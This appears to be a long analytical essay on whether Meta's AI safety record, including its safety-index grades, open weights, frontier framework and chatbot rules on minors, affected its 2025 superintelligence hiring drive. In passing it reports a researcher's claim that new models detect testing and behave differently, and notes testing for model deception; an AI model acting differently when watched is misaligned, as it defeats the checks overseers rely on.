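| Study | What made the employers differ | Effect as a share of pay | On $10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues, Swiss wages | An industry rating one standard deviation worse | 7–15% | $0.7–1.5 million |
| Burbano, Mechanical Turk | Gifts to charity | 12% | $1.2 million |
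| Burbano, Elance | A stated wish to do good | 44% | $4.4 million |
| Hedblom and colleagues | Charitable clients served at cost | About 27% | $2.7 million |
| Colonnelli and colleagues, skilled workers | A mention of ESG | 16% | $1.6 million |
| Stern | Freedom to publish | 25% | $2.5 million |

The figure for Hedblom and colleagues is a rough conversion because they measured applications, not pay demands. It equates the four sentences with three-quarters of a raise from $11 to $15.

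If Meta offered this researcher $25 million, the offer would cover any amount in the last column with more than $10 million left over. To refuse on safety grounds alone, the researcher would have to value the rival's better record at $15 million a year, far more than any of the average effects implies.

The amount workers give up may not grow in proportion to their pay. Someone earning $200,000 might give up $20,000 to avoid a company they disapprove of. If that dislike is worth a fixed amount, it is still worth $20,000 to them at a salary of $10 million, and would add little to what Meta has to pay. It would stay at 10% of pay only if people cared much less about each extra dollar as they got richer. They probably do to some extent, but no experimenter can afford to test this with offers of that size.

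The table may also understate Meta's difficulty, because most of it concerns employers with something good to advertise, while Meta's problem was a bad record. In Schneider and colleagues' second laboratory experiment, participants wanted more money to take the harmful job than a neutral one, but they would not take a pay cut for a job that helped the gun-safety group. If AI researchers feel the same way, a bad safety record could raise a company's costs by more than an equally good record would lower them.

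Averages also don't show how many people would refuse at almost any price. In the first experiment, about a fifth of the honest participants turned down the chance to ask for 17 times the normal pay. But the 28 six-person groups bidding for dishonest work still filled nearly four jobs a round for a few extra francs, and Meta needed to hire a much smaller share of its pool.

### What AI professionals say they would refuse

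In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a survey of about 160 AI professionals in the United States on their attitudes to working on Pentagon-funded projects. Most felt positive or neutral about such work, and they were more willing to do it if the purpose was humanitarian. Discomfort about how the military would use their work was a leading reason for declining.

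Baobao Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence about Meta in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They asked 524 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences how much they trusted various organisations to develop AI in the public interest. The researchers had moderate trust in most Western technology companies, but low trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook, as Meta was then called. So, several years before the hiring drive, AI researchers already trusted Meta less than the competitors it would later recruit from.

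That is good evidence that researchers care who develops AI and consider some big companies worse than others, but much weaker evidence that they act on those views. Facebook ran one of the world's most respected AI laboratories throughout those years, and many talented people worked there. The respondents may also have been thinking more about privacy and political manipulation than about the safety of AI models.

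No published survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to cover how much money it would take to bring researchers to a lab they distrust. Their behaviour is a better test than a survey, because people give up nothing by answering one. In a few well-known cases, AI staff have acted on their principles at some personal sacrifice.

### The protest over Project Maven

Staff won the best-known victory at Google, which began work in 2017 on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. In the spring of 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons. That October it stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly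 because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

The dozen who resigned gave up good jobs, but engineers with Google on their CVs could easily find others. Almost all the protesters stayed and kept their pay. Google's managers probably worried about both losing more of them and the newspaper coverage, and it is hard to say which mattered more. The change also did not last. In February 2025, a few months before Zuckerberg began recruiting for his new lab, Google removed from its principles the promise not to build AI for weapons.

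The protesters had an advantage over people worried about Meta's safety record because they objected to a particular contract, and Google's managers knew exactly what would satisfy them. A demand to "take safety more seriously" is much vaguer, and a company can claim to have met it without changing much.

### Resignations at OpenAI and Anthropic

Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024 is the clearest example of a researcher leaving one lab for a more careful one. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and Leike's co-lead on the safety team, resigned the same month. The team had existed for less than a year, and according to Lazzaro, OpenAI never gave it the resources it had promised.

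The amount he gave up does not seem to be public. He may have lost some unvested shares, but the best-paid AI researchers were already getting packages of up to $10 million, and Anthropic had strong reason to make him a good offer. His move shows that a safety researcher will change employers to get safety work done, but not how much money he would have turned down to do so.

OpenAI responded by disbanding the team, the opposite of what Leike had wanted. But later that month its board set up a new safety committee, whose members included Sam Altman, the chief executive.

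Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, left OpenAI a few weeks before Leike. Departing staff who would not sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement stood to lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. After the arrangement became public, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's vested shares and released former employees from the agreement. The sum Kokotajlo was willing to give up was a far larger share of his wealth than anything in the wage studies, but a small fraction of what Meta offered its most sought-after recruits a year later.

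Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He warned in a public letter that the world was in peril and said he hoped to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. Neither resignation is known to have changed the employer's plans.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic later in the year attracted far more attention. Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, reportedly gave up options and shares two months before they were due to vest, according to Ynetnews' *Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI shaken by billion-dollar pay, exits and fears*. In a manifesto that drew tens of millions of views, he argued that AI companies were knowingly compromising on oversight and testing to keep up with OpenAI and China, and that the newest models could detect testing and behaved differently as a result.

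The timing makes his stated reason more believable, since waiting two months would have made him richer. Some people still suspected personal motives. The value of the shares is not public. Ynetnews reports no change at Anthropic in response.

Coxon's resignation is weak evidence that researchers will push careless companies to improve by moving to careful ones. He left Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety, and his complaint was about the whole industry. Someone who agreed with him would have little reason to prefer Anthropic to Meta, and might conclude that they should leave AI development altogether.

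### Leaving an employer and turning one down

Nearly all these people left, or threatened to leave, a company they already knew. Leike knew his team was short of resources because he ran it. The Google engineers learned about Maven from colleagues. Someone with an offer from Meta in 2025 had to rely on published reports, gossip and what the recruiter said. It's also easier to feel responsible for what one's own employer does than for what a prospective employer might do.

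Many of the people who resigned also worked on safety or the social effects of AI, so like Leike they had a practical reason to leave that engineers who train large models lack. Maven is the main exception, since thousands of ordinary engineers signed the letter, but they gave up very little by doing so.

Refusals of new offers are rarer, at least in public. During the Maven protest, a group of students, many of them at Stanford, pledged not to interview with Google while it was involved in such work. In 2021 Luke Stark, who studies the ethics of AI at Western University in Canada, turned down a $60,000 research award from Google over its treatment of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the leaders of its ethical AI team. Others must have said no without telling anyone, and a candidate who ignores a recruiter's email is less likely to make the news than a researcher who resigns from a famous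 lab.

Others with the same worries have taken roles at AI companies. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of AI safety research, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee in 2026. Ynetnews reports that he said at the time that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to protect the world adequately against a catastrophic loss of control.

The wage studies and the resignations both show that some people will give up money to avoid work they think is wrong, and a few will give up a great deal. But the workers in the experiments were choosing between small sums, and the researchers who resigned gave up money to leave a company they had come to distrust while working there. None of them is known to have turned down an offer from a new employer for several times their current pay.

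## What researchers could know of Meta's safety record in 2025

When Zuckerberg began recruiting in 2025, a grade for Meta's safety practices was already public. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other powerful technologies, had published its first AI Safety Index, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, in December 2024. The institute had asked outside experts to grade six AI developers, and Meta came last with an F.

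### How the AI Safety Index works

The institute's staff gather evidence on each company from its policies, research papers, news reports and model cards, which describe a new model and the tests its developer ran on it. They also send each company a questionnaire. They sort the evidence under several dozen indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release, and group the indicators into six domains. A panel of academics and nonprofit leaders then grades each company in each domain, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The panellists decide how much each indicator matters. They apply fixed standards, so in principle every company could get an A. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

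The second edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) ranked Meta fifth of seven companies, ahead of two Chinese companies, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. Institute staff collected evidence from 24 March to 24 June 2025. The panel finished grading on 9 July, and the institute published the results on 17 July.

| Company | Overall, December 2024 | Overall, July 2025 | Risk assessment, July 2025 | Safety frameworks, July 2025 | Existential safety, July 2025 |
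|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.5) | C (2.15) | D (1.0) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C (2.2) | C (2.0) | F (0.67) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C- (1.8) | D+ (1.5) | D- (0.77) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.0) | D+ (1.5) | F (0.33) |

About half of Meta's improvement came from safety frameworks, because it had published one after the first edition. Its score for risk assessment fell. Meta said it had tested whether Llama 4 could help with cyberattacks or with making chemical and biological weapons, but it gave no figures and hardly any detail. Anthropic described more than ten tests of biological and chemical risk alone for a model it released the month after Llama 4.

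The institute admits that it can't easily tell a company that does little on safety from one that discloses little. Some of the grades also depend on a company's opinions. In December the panel marked Meta down because its leaders had repeatedly dismissed extreme risks from AI and the company had lobbied against safety laws. LeCun was the best known of these leaders, and a researcher who agreed with him would have thought better of Meta for this.

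Candidates could easily have come across Meta's F. Tom's Guide ran the headline *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, and *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for engineers, also covered the grades. Nobody seems to have asked Meta's recruits whether they had seen them. But people who built models at OpenAI or Google DeepMind had little need for a scorecard, because they could read Llama 4's model card, compare it with their own employer's and ask former colleagues at Meta about anything it left out.

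### Giving the weights away

The most visible difference between Meta and the companies it was recruiting from was that Meta let anyone download its leading models. A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for abuse, cut off users and fix faults, but one that releases them can't do this for downloaded copies. Anyone with the weights can also remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. Both panels criticised Meta for this. In November 2024, Reuters had already reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an early Llama model.

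Meta had a serious counterargument based on the openness of its models. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that open source would keep power from being concentrated in a few companies (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) adds that outsiders can examine an open model, which helps the company find risks it has missed. The first panel's evidence gives this some support. Safety researchers could download Llama and do what they liked with it, but they had to apply for free access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models and remained subject to the usual restrictions. Panellists also accepted that Meta's approach might reduce the danger of a few companies holding too much power.

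Meta tried to measure how much Llama 3.1 adds to the harm people can already do without it. It gave 62 of its own staff hacking challenges, first with only the internet and then with the model as well. In a separate trial, teams of two spent six hours planning a chemical or biological attack, some with Llama's help and some without, and experts judged the plans. Meta reported no significant benefit from the model in either trial. But the Future of Life Institute noted that Meta's description did not mention removing the model's safeguards first. This matters because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

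By mid-2025 the argument over Llama had become less urgent. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* describes DeepSeek closing the gap with the best private models while Llama 4 fell short of expectations. If Meta had not released Llama 4, people with bad intentions could still have downloaded a model at least as good from a Chinese company.

The new lab, however, was hiring researchers to build much stronger models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a November update by Yoshua Bengio's team of experts, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A recruit who expected Meta to build superintelligence and release its weights had a far better reason to hesitate than Llama 4's capabilities provided.

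### The Frontier AI Framework

On 3 February 2025, Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework, which raised the company's score in the second index. Meta had promised a safety framework nine months earlier at an international AI summit in Seoul.

The framework starts from catastrophes that Meta wants to prevent, such as an AI that can break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. For each one, Meta's staff and outside experts work out a threat scenario, an essential part of the route to that catastrophe. They then test whether a model would help someone carry it out, and assign the model to one of three levels:

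- **Critical:** the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, and Meta can't sufficiently reduce the risk. Meta stops developing it.
- **High:** the model would give significant help without making the scenario possible. Meta doesn't release it unless it can bring the risk down to moderate.
- **Moderate:** the model would give no significant help. Meta can release it.

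The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, acknowledged that this was a real concession from a company that had campaigned so hard for open release, but objected that the framework dealt only with misuse by people. The February version covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but has no threshold for an AI that escapes human control. Google DeepMind and Anthropic were already testing their models for signs of deception. Meta added a loss-of-control threshold in its later *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

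The word "uniquely" also limits the framework to catastrophes that nobody could cause with existing tools. On a natural reading, a dangerous ability would stop counting against a Meta model once a competitor released a model with the same ability. Meta does not commit to a fixed set of tests, and its own senior managers make the final judgement about how much help a model gives.

Still, Meta's framework was broadly similar to other companies'. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists nine companies with thresholds of this general kind, including Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The second panel gave Meta's framework the same score as Google DeepMind's and praised its plans for modelling threats. A candidate comparing those two companies' published promises would have had little reason to prefer Google's.

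### Two announcements in July

On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright, and another that asks developers of the most powerful models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents.

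Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July that Meta would not sign the code, which he said created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said that month that they would sign, although Google complained that Europe's rules might slow AI development there.

Meta's refusal set it apart from the three labs with the best grades, but it's hard to know how much a researcher should have inferred from it. The AI Act still applied to Meta, and Kaplan could also cite more than 40 large European companies that wanted the Act delayed. A candidate who disliked regulation might have sympathised with Meta, while one who wanted enforceable safety rules had just seen it reject fairly mild ones.

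By contrast, the other announcement suggested caution. In his 30 July letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A year earlier, he had called open source necessary for a good future with AI.

Researchers could see the new position as progress if they had feared that Meta would publish dangerous weights, or as a retreat if they had admired Llama for being open. Whatever its views on safety, Meta also had an obvious commercial reason to keep its researchers' work private, because it had just spent heavily on hiring them.

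### Chatbots and children

Meta had a reputation for harming children before it launched its AI assistant. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, released internal research on how Instagram affected teenage girls, and in 2023 dozens of US states sued Meta over the effects of its apps on young people.

The concern extended to Meta's chatbots before the hiring drive began. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* found that the chatbots would hold sexual conversations with underage users. Fortune (2025), summarising the investigation, wrote that Zuckerberg had reportedly pushed to make the chatbots more engaging by loosening their restrictions. Meta called the newspaper's test "manufactured" but did not deny the behaviour. In a letter of 29 April, senators told Zuckerberg that Meta had again put profit ahead of children's safety (U.S. Senate, 2025).

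A more damaging report came on 14 August, when Reuters published the contents of Meta's rules for its chatbots. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), a reprint of the story, describes a document of more than 200 pages that allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child, though it forbade describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. The document also allowed chatbots to produce false medical information and to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

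Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. The company confirmed the document was genuine. It said the passages on children were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. The next day Senator Josh Hawley (2025) told Zuckerberg to preserve the relevant records for Congress.

The *Journal* had found chatbots behaving badly, which Meta could blame on a product fault or an unfair test. Reuters gave researchers much stronger evidence of the company's character by showing that people at Meta had considered such conversations and written down that they were acceptable.

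### What came too late to deter anyone

Most of the clearest evidence against Meta appeared after many recruits had already accepted.

| Date | Safety record | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2024 | First AI Safety Index gives Meta an F | |
| 3 February 2025 | Meta publishes its Frontier AI Framework | |
| 5 April | Llama 4 comes out with few details of its risk tests | |
| Late April | *Wall Street Journal* report on chatbots and minors | |
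| 12 June | | Meta announces the Scale AI deal and hires Wang |
| 30 June | | Zuckerberg announces MSL and names eleven recruits |
| 17 July | Second AI Safety Index gives Meta a D | |
| 18 July | Meta refuses to sign the EU code | |
| 30 July | Zuckerberg's letter on superintelligence | |
| 14 August | Reuters reveals the chatbot rules | |
| Mid-August | | Meta has hired more than 50 people; a freeze follows |

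The eleven people in the June memo could have known about the F grade, the framework, Llama 4's thin documentation and the *Journal*'s findings, but not about the EU refusal or the Reuters investigation. What they could have known was enough to worry someone who cared about safety, but a researcher would have needed some interest in the subject to piece it together.

Roughly three dozen other recruits signed, or at least were publicly reported, between the end of June and the middle of August. Most of their contract dates aren't public, so some may still have been deciding when the July news arrived. If they looked at the new index, they saw that Meta's grade had gone up. The institute noted that its panel had not considered the superintelligence announcement, so even the July grade reflected Meta before the new lab existed.

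The Reuters story came out just as the hiring was ending. It could have made new employees regret their decision or put off people Meta approached later, but it can't explain why anyone turned Meta down in June or July.

### Two kinds of bad name

Meta had a bad reputation both for already harming people and for being careless about future catastrophes, and the two may not have put off the same researchers.

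Meta's record on child safety was far more widely known. A researcher's parents and friends had probably heard concerns about Instagram's effect on teenagers, but few would have had a view on thresholds for biological weapons. If people avoid disreputable employers partly because of what others will think, the child safety record should have been the bigger obstacle to hiring.

On the other hand, researchers who train large models can easily regard Instagram as someone else's responsibility. Some people, like those in Schneider and colleagues' gun-safety experiment, want above all to avoid taking part in harm. Someone at TBD Lab, which kept largely to itself, could tell themselves that they had no part in what happened to teenagers on Meta's apps. The chatbot rules made that harder to believe, since they covered what staff should accept when training Meta's AI products as well as when designing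 them, but the rules became public only in August.

Catastrophic risk is much closer to a model builder's own work. If a future model helps someone make a weapon, the people who trained it can't blame the app designers. But researchers who consider such risks exaggerated would have had no reason to think less of Meta because of them. Those who take the risks very seriously may refuse to train frontier models for any company, in which case Meta never had a chance of hiring them.

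For most model builders, then, child safety was probably an easier reason than catastrophic risk to think Meta worse than its rivals, though catastrophic risk was probably the more personal concern. The AI Safety Index is a poor guide to child safety because its "current harms" domain in July 2025 covered general safety benchmarks, resistance to attack, watermarks and privacy, but had no separate indicator for how chatbots treat children. A candidate could have had a low opinion of Meta without paying any attention to the index.

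### How far below the others Meta was

Meta's published grades were often only modestly below those of the recruits' former employers. In the December edition, the only one available when the first recruits signed, Meta scored 0.67 points below OpenAI, 0.90 below Google DeepMind and 1.48 below Anthropic. One point is a full letter grade. The gap was therefore more than twice as large for someone leaving Anthropic as for someone leaving OpenAI, which supplied most of the names in the June memo.

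The difference almost disappears in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as humans. In July OpenAI and Meta both got an F in this domain. One panellist wrote that OpenAI had lost most of its researchers in this area, a loss its own staff had seen. The panel thought none of the seven companies had a coherent plan. A researcher who agreed might not have seen much difference between building superintelligence at OpenAI and building it at Meta for more money.

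OpenAI did do better than Meta in other ways, scoring more than a grade higher on testing its models for danger and two grades higher on sharing information. It was also the only one of the seven companies to have published its whistleblowing policy, though only after its non-disparagement agreements had come to light. The panel cited past retaliation at both Meta and Google DeepMind against employees who had spoken up. This should have worried anyone who hoped to join Meta and improve it from inside, but a recruit from Google DeepMind would have been leaving a company criticized for the same thing.

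Recruits from Apple could make no such comparison, because neither edition graded Apple. The institute chose companies by how well their leading models performed, and Apple's were well behind. The move was still a large change for these researchers, because at Apple they had been working on models too weak to do much harm, and Zuckerberg was asking them to help build superintelligence.

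## What Meta offered and who accepted

The most famous figure from Meta's hiring drive came from Sam Altman, chief executive of its competitor OpenAI. In June 2025 he said Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million and even more in yearly pay, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025). He was speaking on his brother's podcast, Uncapped, and added that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted so far.

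### The disputed figures

On 26 June, nine days after that report, Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai announced that they were joining Meta from OpenAI's Zurich office, which they had co-founded. Beyer called the $100 million "fake news" (Gerut, 2025, *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water*). When someone suggested online that Altman had named a huge sum so that people with smaller offers would feel cheated, Beyer agreed and called it "a brilliant move".

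Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff that Altman was being dishonest. He said that very few people were getting such offers, all for senior leadership roles, and that the money was "all these different things" rather than a sign-on bonus, according to The Verge's *Meta says it’s winning the talent war with OpenAI*.

Wired then reported packages of up to $300 million over four years, with $100 million in the first year of some deals. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, a summary of the reporting, Meta spokesman Andy Stone called such statements false and said people had "misrepresented" the company's pay "all over the place". Zuckerberg was less categorical, saying in July that many of the published numbers were inaccurate but that there was "an absolute premium for the best and most talented people", quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes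 could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley*.

The best-documented package went to Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's AI models team. Bloomberg first put it at tens of millions of dollars a year. It later raised this to more than $200 million over several years, in a story carried by The Japan Times, and said that other major recruits had similar deals. Meta confirmed that it had hired Pang, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Reportedly Paying an Apple Engineer Over $200 Million*, but it does not seem to have confirmed the sum. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) relays still higher figures for two researchers who first refused and later joined: $250 million over four years for Matt Deitke, and up to $1.5 billion over at least six years for Andrew Tulloch, a figure Meta disputed.

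Everyone arguing about these numbers had an interest in them. Altman wanted his staff to think poorly of any ordinary offer. Bosworth was talking to Meta employees, whose median pay in 2024 was $417,400 and who might well have asked why a newcomer deserved hundreds of times as much. Bloomberg's figures came from anonymous sources.

Bosworth objected to the phrase "signing bonus" and to the idea that everyone was getting such offers, but according to Wired he accepted that some new recruits had been offered $100 million in total pay. So Meta almost certainly offered a few packages of that size. There is little reason to think that most of the 50 or so recruits got one.

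### How much of the money reaches the recruit

Some of the money in an MSL package only replaced what the recruit lost by moving. 9to5Mac's *Meta offered Apple’s head of foundation models more than $200M* quotes Bloomberg as saying the signing bonus could be larger for people who had to give up start-up shares.

Vesting usually depended on performance as well as time. The shares could take longer than the usual four years to vest, and Meta could vary the payout with its share price. Lutz (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*, says the shares often vested immediately, but that article began as an AI-generated draft, and Bloomberg's sources said Pang would get the full sum only if he stayed for years and Meta's shares did well.

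In a hypothetical example, a recruit accepts $200 million over five years, made up of $1 million a year in salary, a $15 million signing bonus and $180 million in shares that vest in equal yearly parts. Half of each year's shares depend on targets for Meta's share price.

- If the recruit stays five years and Meta hits every target, they receive $200 million.
- If they leave after two years and Meta has hit its targets, they receive $89 million.
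- If they leave after two years and Meta has missed its targets, they receive $53 million.
- If they also gave up $15 million in shares at their old employer, they are $38 million better off before tax, not counting the salary they would have earned there.

The last figure is less than a fifth of the headline sum. A cautious candidate would value the package somewhere between the extremes, so headline sums exaggerate how much money Meta used to overcome any doubts. The structure also makes it expensive to resign over doubts that arise after joining. If this recruit learned something alarming about Meta's safety practices at the end of the second year, resigning would cost up to $111 million.

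Meta had an advantage over private companies because employees can sell its shares on the stock market once they vest. Some of its offers also seem to have included a lot of cash. The venture capitalist Deedy Das, quoted by Fortune (2025), claimed in June that Zuckerberg was personally negotiating "$10M+/yr in cold hard liquid money" with people at big AI labs. Someone whose wealth consisted of OpenAI or Anthropic shares might have found such an offer attractive even if the shares were worth more on paper.

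### Who joined

The table lists the main recruits named in the summer of 2025 by Meta, the press or the recruits themselves, along with Luke Metz, who joined a year later. It leaves out more than half of the people Meta had hired by mid-August 2025. Each date is that of an announcement or press report, and some people had agreed to join earlier.

| Former employer | Recruits | Date |
|---|---|---|
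| OpenAI | Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov, Xiaohua Zhai | 26 June 2025 |
| OpenAI | Shuchao Bi, Hongyu Ren, Jiahui Yu, Shengjia Zhao | 28 June 2025 |
| OpenAI | Trapit Bansal, Huiwen Chang, Ji Lin | 30 June 2025 |
| OpenAI | Yuanzhi Li | 7 July 2025 |
| OpenAI | Luke Metz | 24 August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Jack Rae | 12 June 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Pei Sun | 30 June 2025 |
| Anthropic | Joel Pobar | 30 June 2025 |
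| Anthropic | Anton Bakhtin | 7 July 2025 |
| Apple | Ruoming Pang | 7 July 2025 |
| Scale AI (start-up) | Alexandr Wang | 12 June 2025 |
| Sesame (start-up) | Johan Schalkwyk | 12 June 2025 |
| NFDG (investment firm) | Nat Friedman | 30 June 2025 |
| Safe Superintelligence (start-up) | Daniel Gross | 3 July 2025 |

In the 30 June memo, which Fortune published, Zuckerberg described what each of the eleven researchers and engineers on his list had done, including work on reasoning models, image generation, voice, and running models at scale. He credited none of them with safety work. The list is therefore weak evidence of whether safety researchers would join Meta, because he was mostly hiring people to make models more capable.

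**Apple.** Pang's move is the least informative about safety, because Apple had no frontier safety programme for him to give up and he had other reasons to leave. Gurman (2025) reported in *Apple loses its top AI models executive to Meta’s hiring spree* that Apple's new AI leadership was considering using models from OpenAI or Anthropic for its voice assistant, Siri. This had hurt morale in Pang's team of about 100, and several of its engineers were telling colleagues they planned to leave too.

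Pang's pay is more revealing than his move. He got one of the largest packages reported, though he should have been fairly cheap if Meta had set each offer at the least the candidate would accept. His team was in trouble, and his employer paid far less than Meta and had no better safety record.

Meta probably paid Pang what it thought he was worth, or what it feared another company might offer. Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, told the Washington Post that someone who raised Meta's profits by 10% would be underpaid at $100 million. Meta's 2024 profit was $62.4 billion, so 10% would be over $6 billion. An employer that thinks this way may pay much more than it needs to, in which case a huge package is poor evidence that the recruit had doubts to overcome. A proper test would check whether similarly senior people from Anthropic got more than Pang, but no such figures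 are public.

Eleven of Meta's recruits in the summer of 2025 came from OpenAI, by far the largest group. OpenAI had a somewhat better safety record than Meta, but it had disbanded its team for controlling future AI a year earlier. These moves suggest that a difference of that size in safety records did not deter everyone.

The three researchers from Zurich had moved together from Google DeepMind to OpenAI in December 2024, so Meta was their third employer in about seven months. People who change labs together that often are probably more attached to each other than to any company.

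Nobody has published how many offers Meta made at each lab, so there is no way to calculate what share of them were accepted. Many OpenAI staff went to Meta, but Meta may have approached more people there than at other labs, so the number who left doesn't show that OpenAI's staff minded Meta's record least.

**Google DeepMind.** Rae had led pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, for Google's Gemini, and Sun had worked on Gemini's reasoning and coding. In the December 2024 AI Safety Index, Google DeepMind scored slightly higher than OpenAI, and both scored above Meta. Two people are too few to show whether Google DeepMind's larger lead over Meta affected recruiting.

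The reputation premium should have been largest for Anthropic's researchers, and only two of the named recruits came from there. One would expect so few if Meta's safety record put some of them off, but Anthropic was also smaller than OpenAI and its shares were rising fast.

Both men had worked for Meta before. Pobar had spent eleven years there, and Bakhtin had helped build Cicero, a Meta program that played the board game Diplomacy. They probably knew what kind of company they were returning to. They also had old colleagues there and may have cared more about them than about Meta's public record. Their moves show that Meta could hire from even the most safety-minded lab, but not that a typical Anthropic researcher would have made the same choice.

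**Safe Superintelligence.** On paper, Gross gave up the most. He was chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, which he had founded in 2024 with Ilya Sutskever and Daniel Levy. The company says its only goal is to build a safe superintelligence. Meta had wanted to buy it, at a time when it was reportedly valued at $32 billion, and turned to hiring Gross when Sutskever refused, according to SiliconANGLE's *Safe Superintelligence CEO Daniel Gross joins Meta’s new AI lab* (2025).

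Gross left his job as CEO of Safe Superintelligence for Meta, whose only published safety grade at the time was an F. His move seems to count against the idea that a commitment to safety keeps people away from careless employers, but he was an entrepreneur and investor, not a safety researcher. He was following Friedman, his partner in the investment firm NFDG. Meta was also putting money into that firm, though reports differ on whether it was taking a stake or buying the whole business. Reuters' *Sutskever to lead Safe Superintelligence after Meta poaches CEO Gross* (2025) says that he went to run Meta's AI products division, a job that hardly existed at Safe Superintelligence because it had no products.

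Safe Superintelligence had also published very little about how it would make superintelligence safe. Gross left a company with a careful mission, but outsiders can't tell whether its practices were more careful than Meta's.

### Recruits who came later

When Luke Metz joined MSL in August 2026, Meta's chatbot rules had been public for a year, and the company had lost a landmark case over social media's harm to children that March. Fried reported that Metz would work under Wang, and MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) describes him as a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab. Two weeks later, Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026) reported that Tulloch, another co-founder of the lab, was leaving Meta.

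Metz's move is stronger evidence than the early moves that a well-known bad record need not stop a leading researcher from joining. However, Meta had become more attractive in other ways. Fried notes that Wang's division had released several new models in the preceding months, so a candidate in 2026 had less reason to worry that Meta could not build a good model. Neither Metz's pay nor his reasons seem to be public.

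Two months earlier, Meta had appointed Dawn Song, a computer security expert from the University of California, Berkeley, as its vice-president of AI research, according to *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026). In 2023 Song signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so some people who worry about catastrophe will work for Meta. She may have hoped to make the company more careful, which would be an example of what Hirschman called voice. But the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the same statement, so signing it did not commit her to avoiding companies that build frontier models.

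### Computing power, colleagues and soup

Meta offered researchers computing power as well as money. Zuckerberg told The Information that having "basically the most compute per researcher" helped Meta to attract the best people as well as to do the work. Researchers with more computing power can test more ideas and wait less for results. In the June memo, he contrasted Meta with "smaller labs" that could not afford as much. That pitch was better suited to people at start-ups or Anthropic than to those at Google.

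He also promised a small group, described in the memo as "talent-dense," that would start on a new generation of models and try to reach the frontier within about a year. For someone at a lab with thousands of employees, joining meant a chance to shape a major model from the beginning.

Meta also offered researchers Zuckerberg's personal attention. *Inside Silicon Valley’s ‘soup wars’* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, Zuckerberg cooked soup and hand-delivered it to researchers he wanted to hire. Access to him has practical value because he controls Meta and can approve a huge computing budget himself. It could also appeal to someone who hoped to improve Meta's safety practices, since the person they would need to persuade had already sought them out.

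Each successful hire made the next one easier. Amy Anton, who recruits AI specialists for the investment firm Lightspeed, told the Washington Post that a big name attracts others, much as a star quarterback does for a football team. Fortune reported that four of the OpenAI researchers in the table signed with Meta on the same Friday. Any safety doubts that made the first few recruits hesitate would have weighed less on later ones, who could see that people they respected had already joined Meta.

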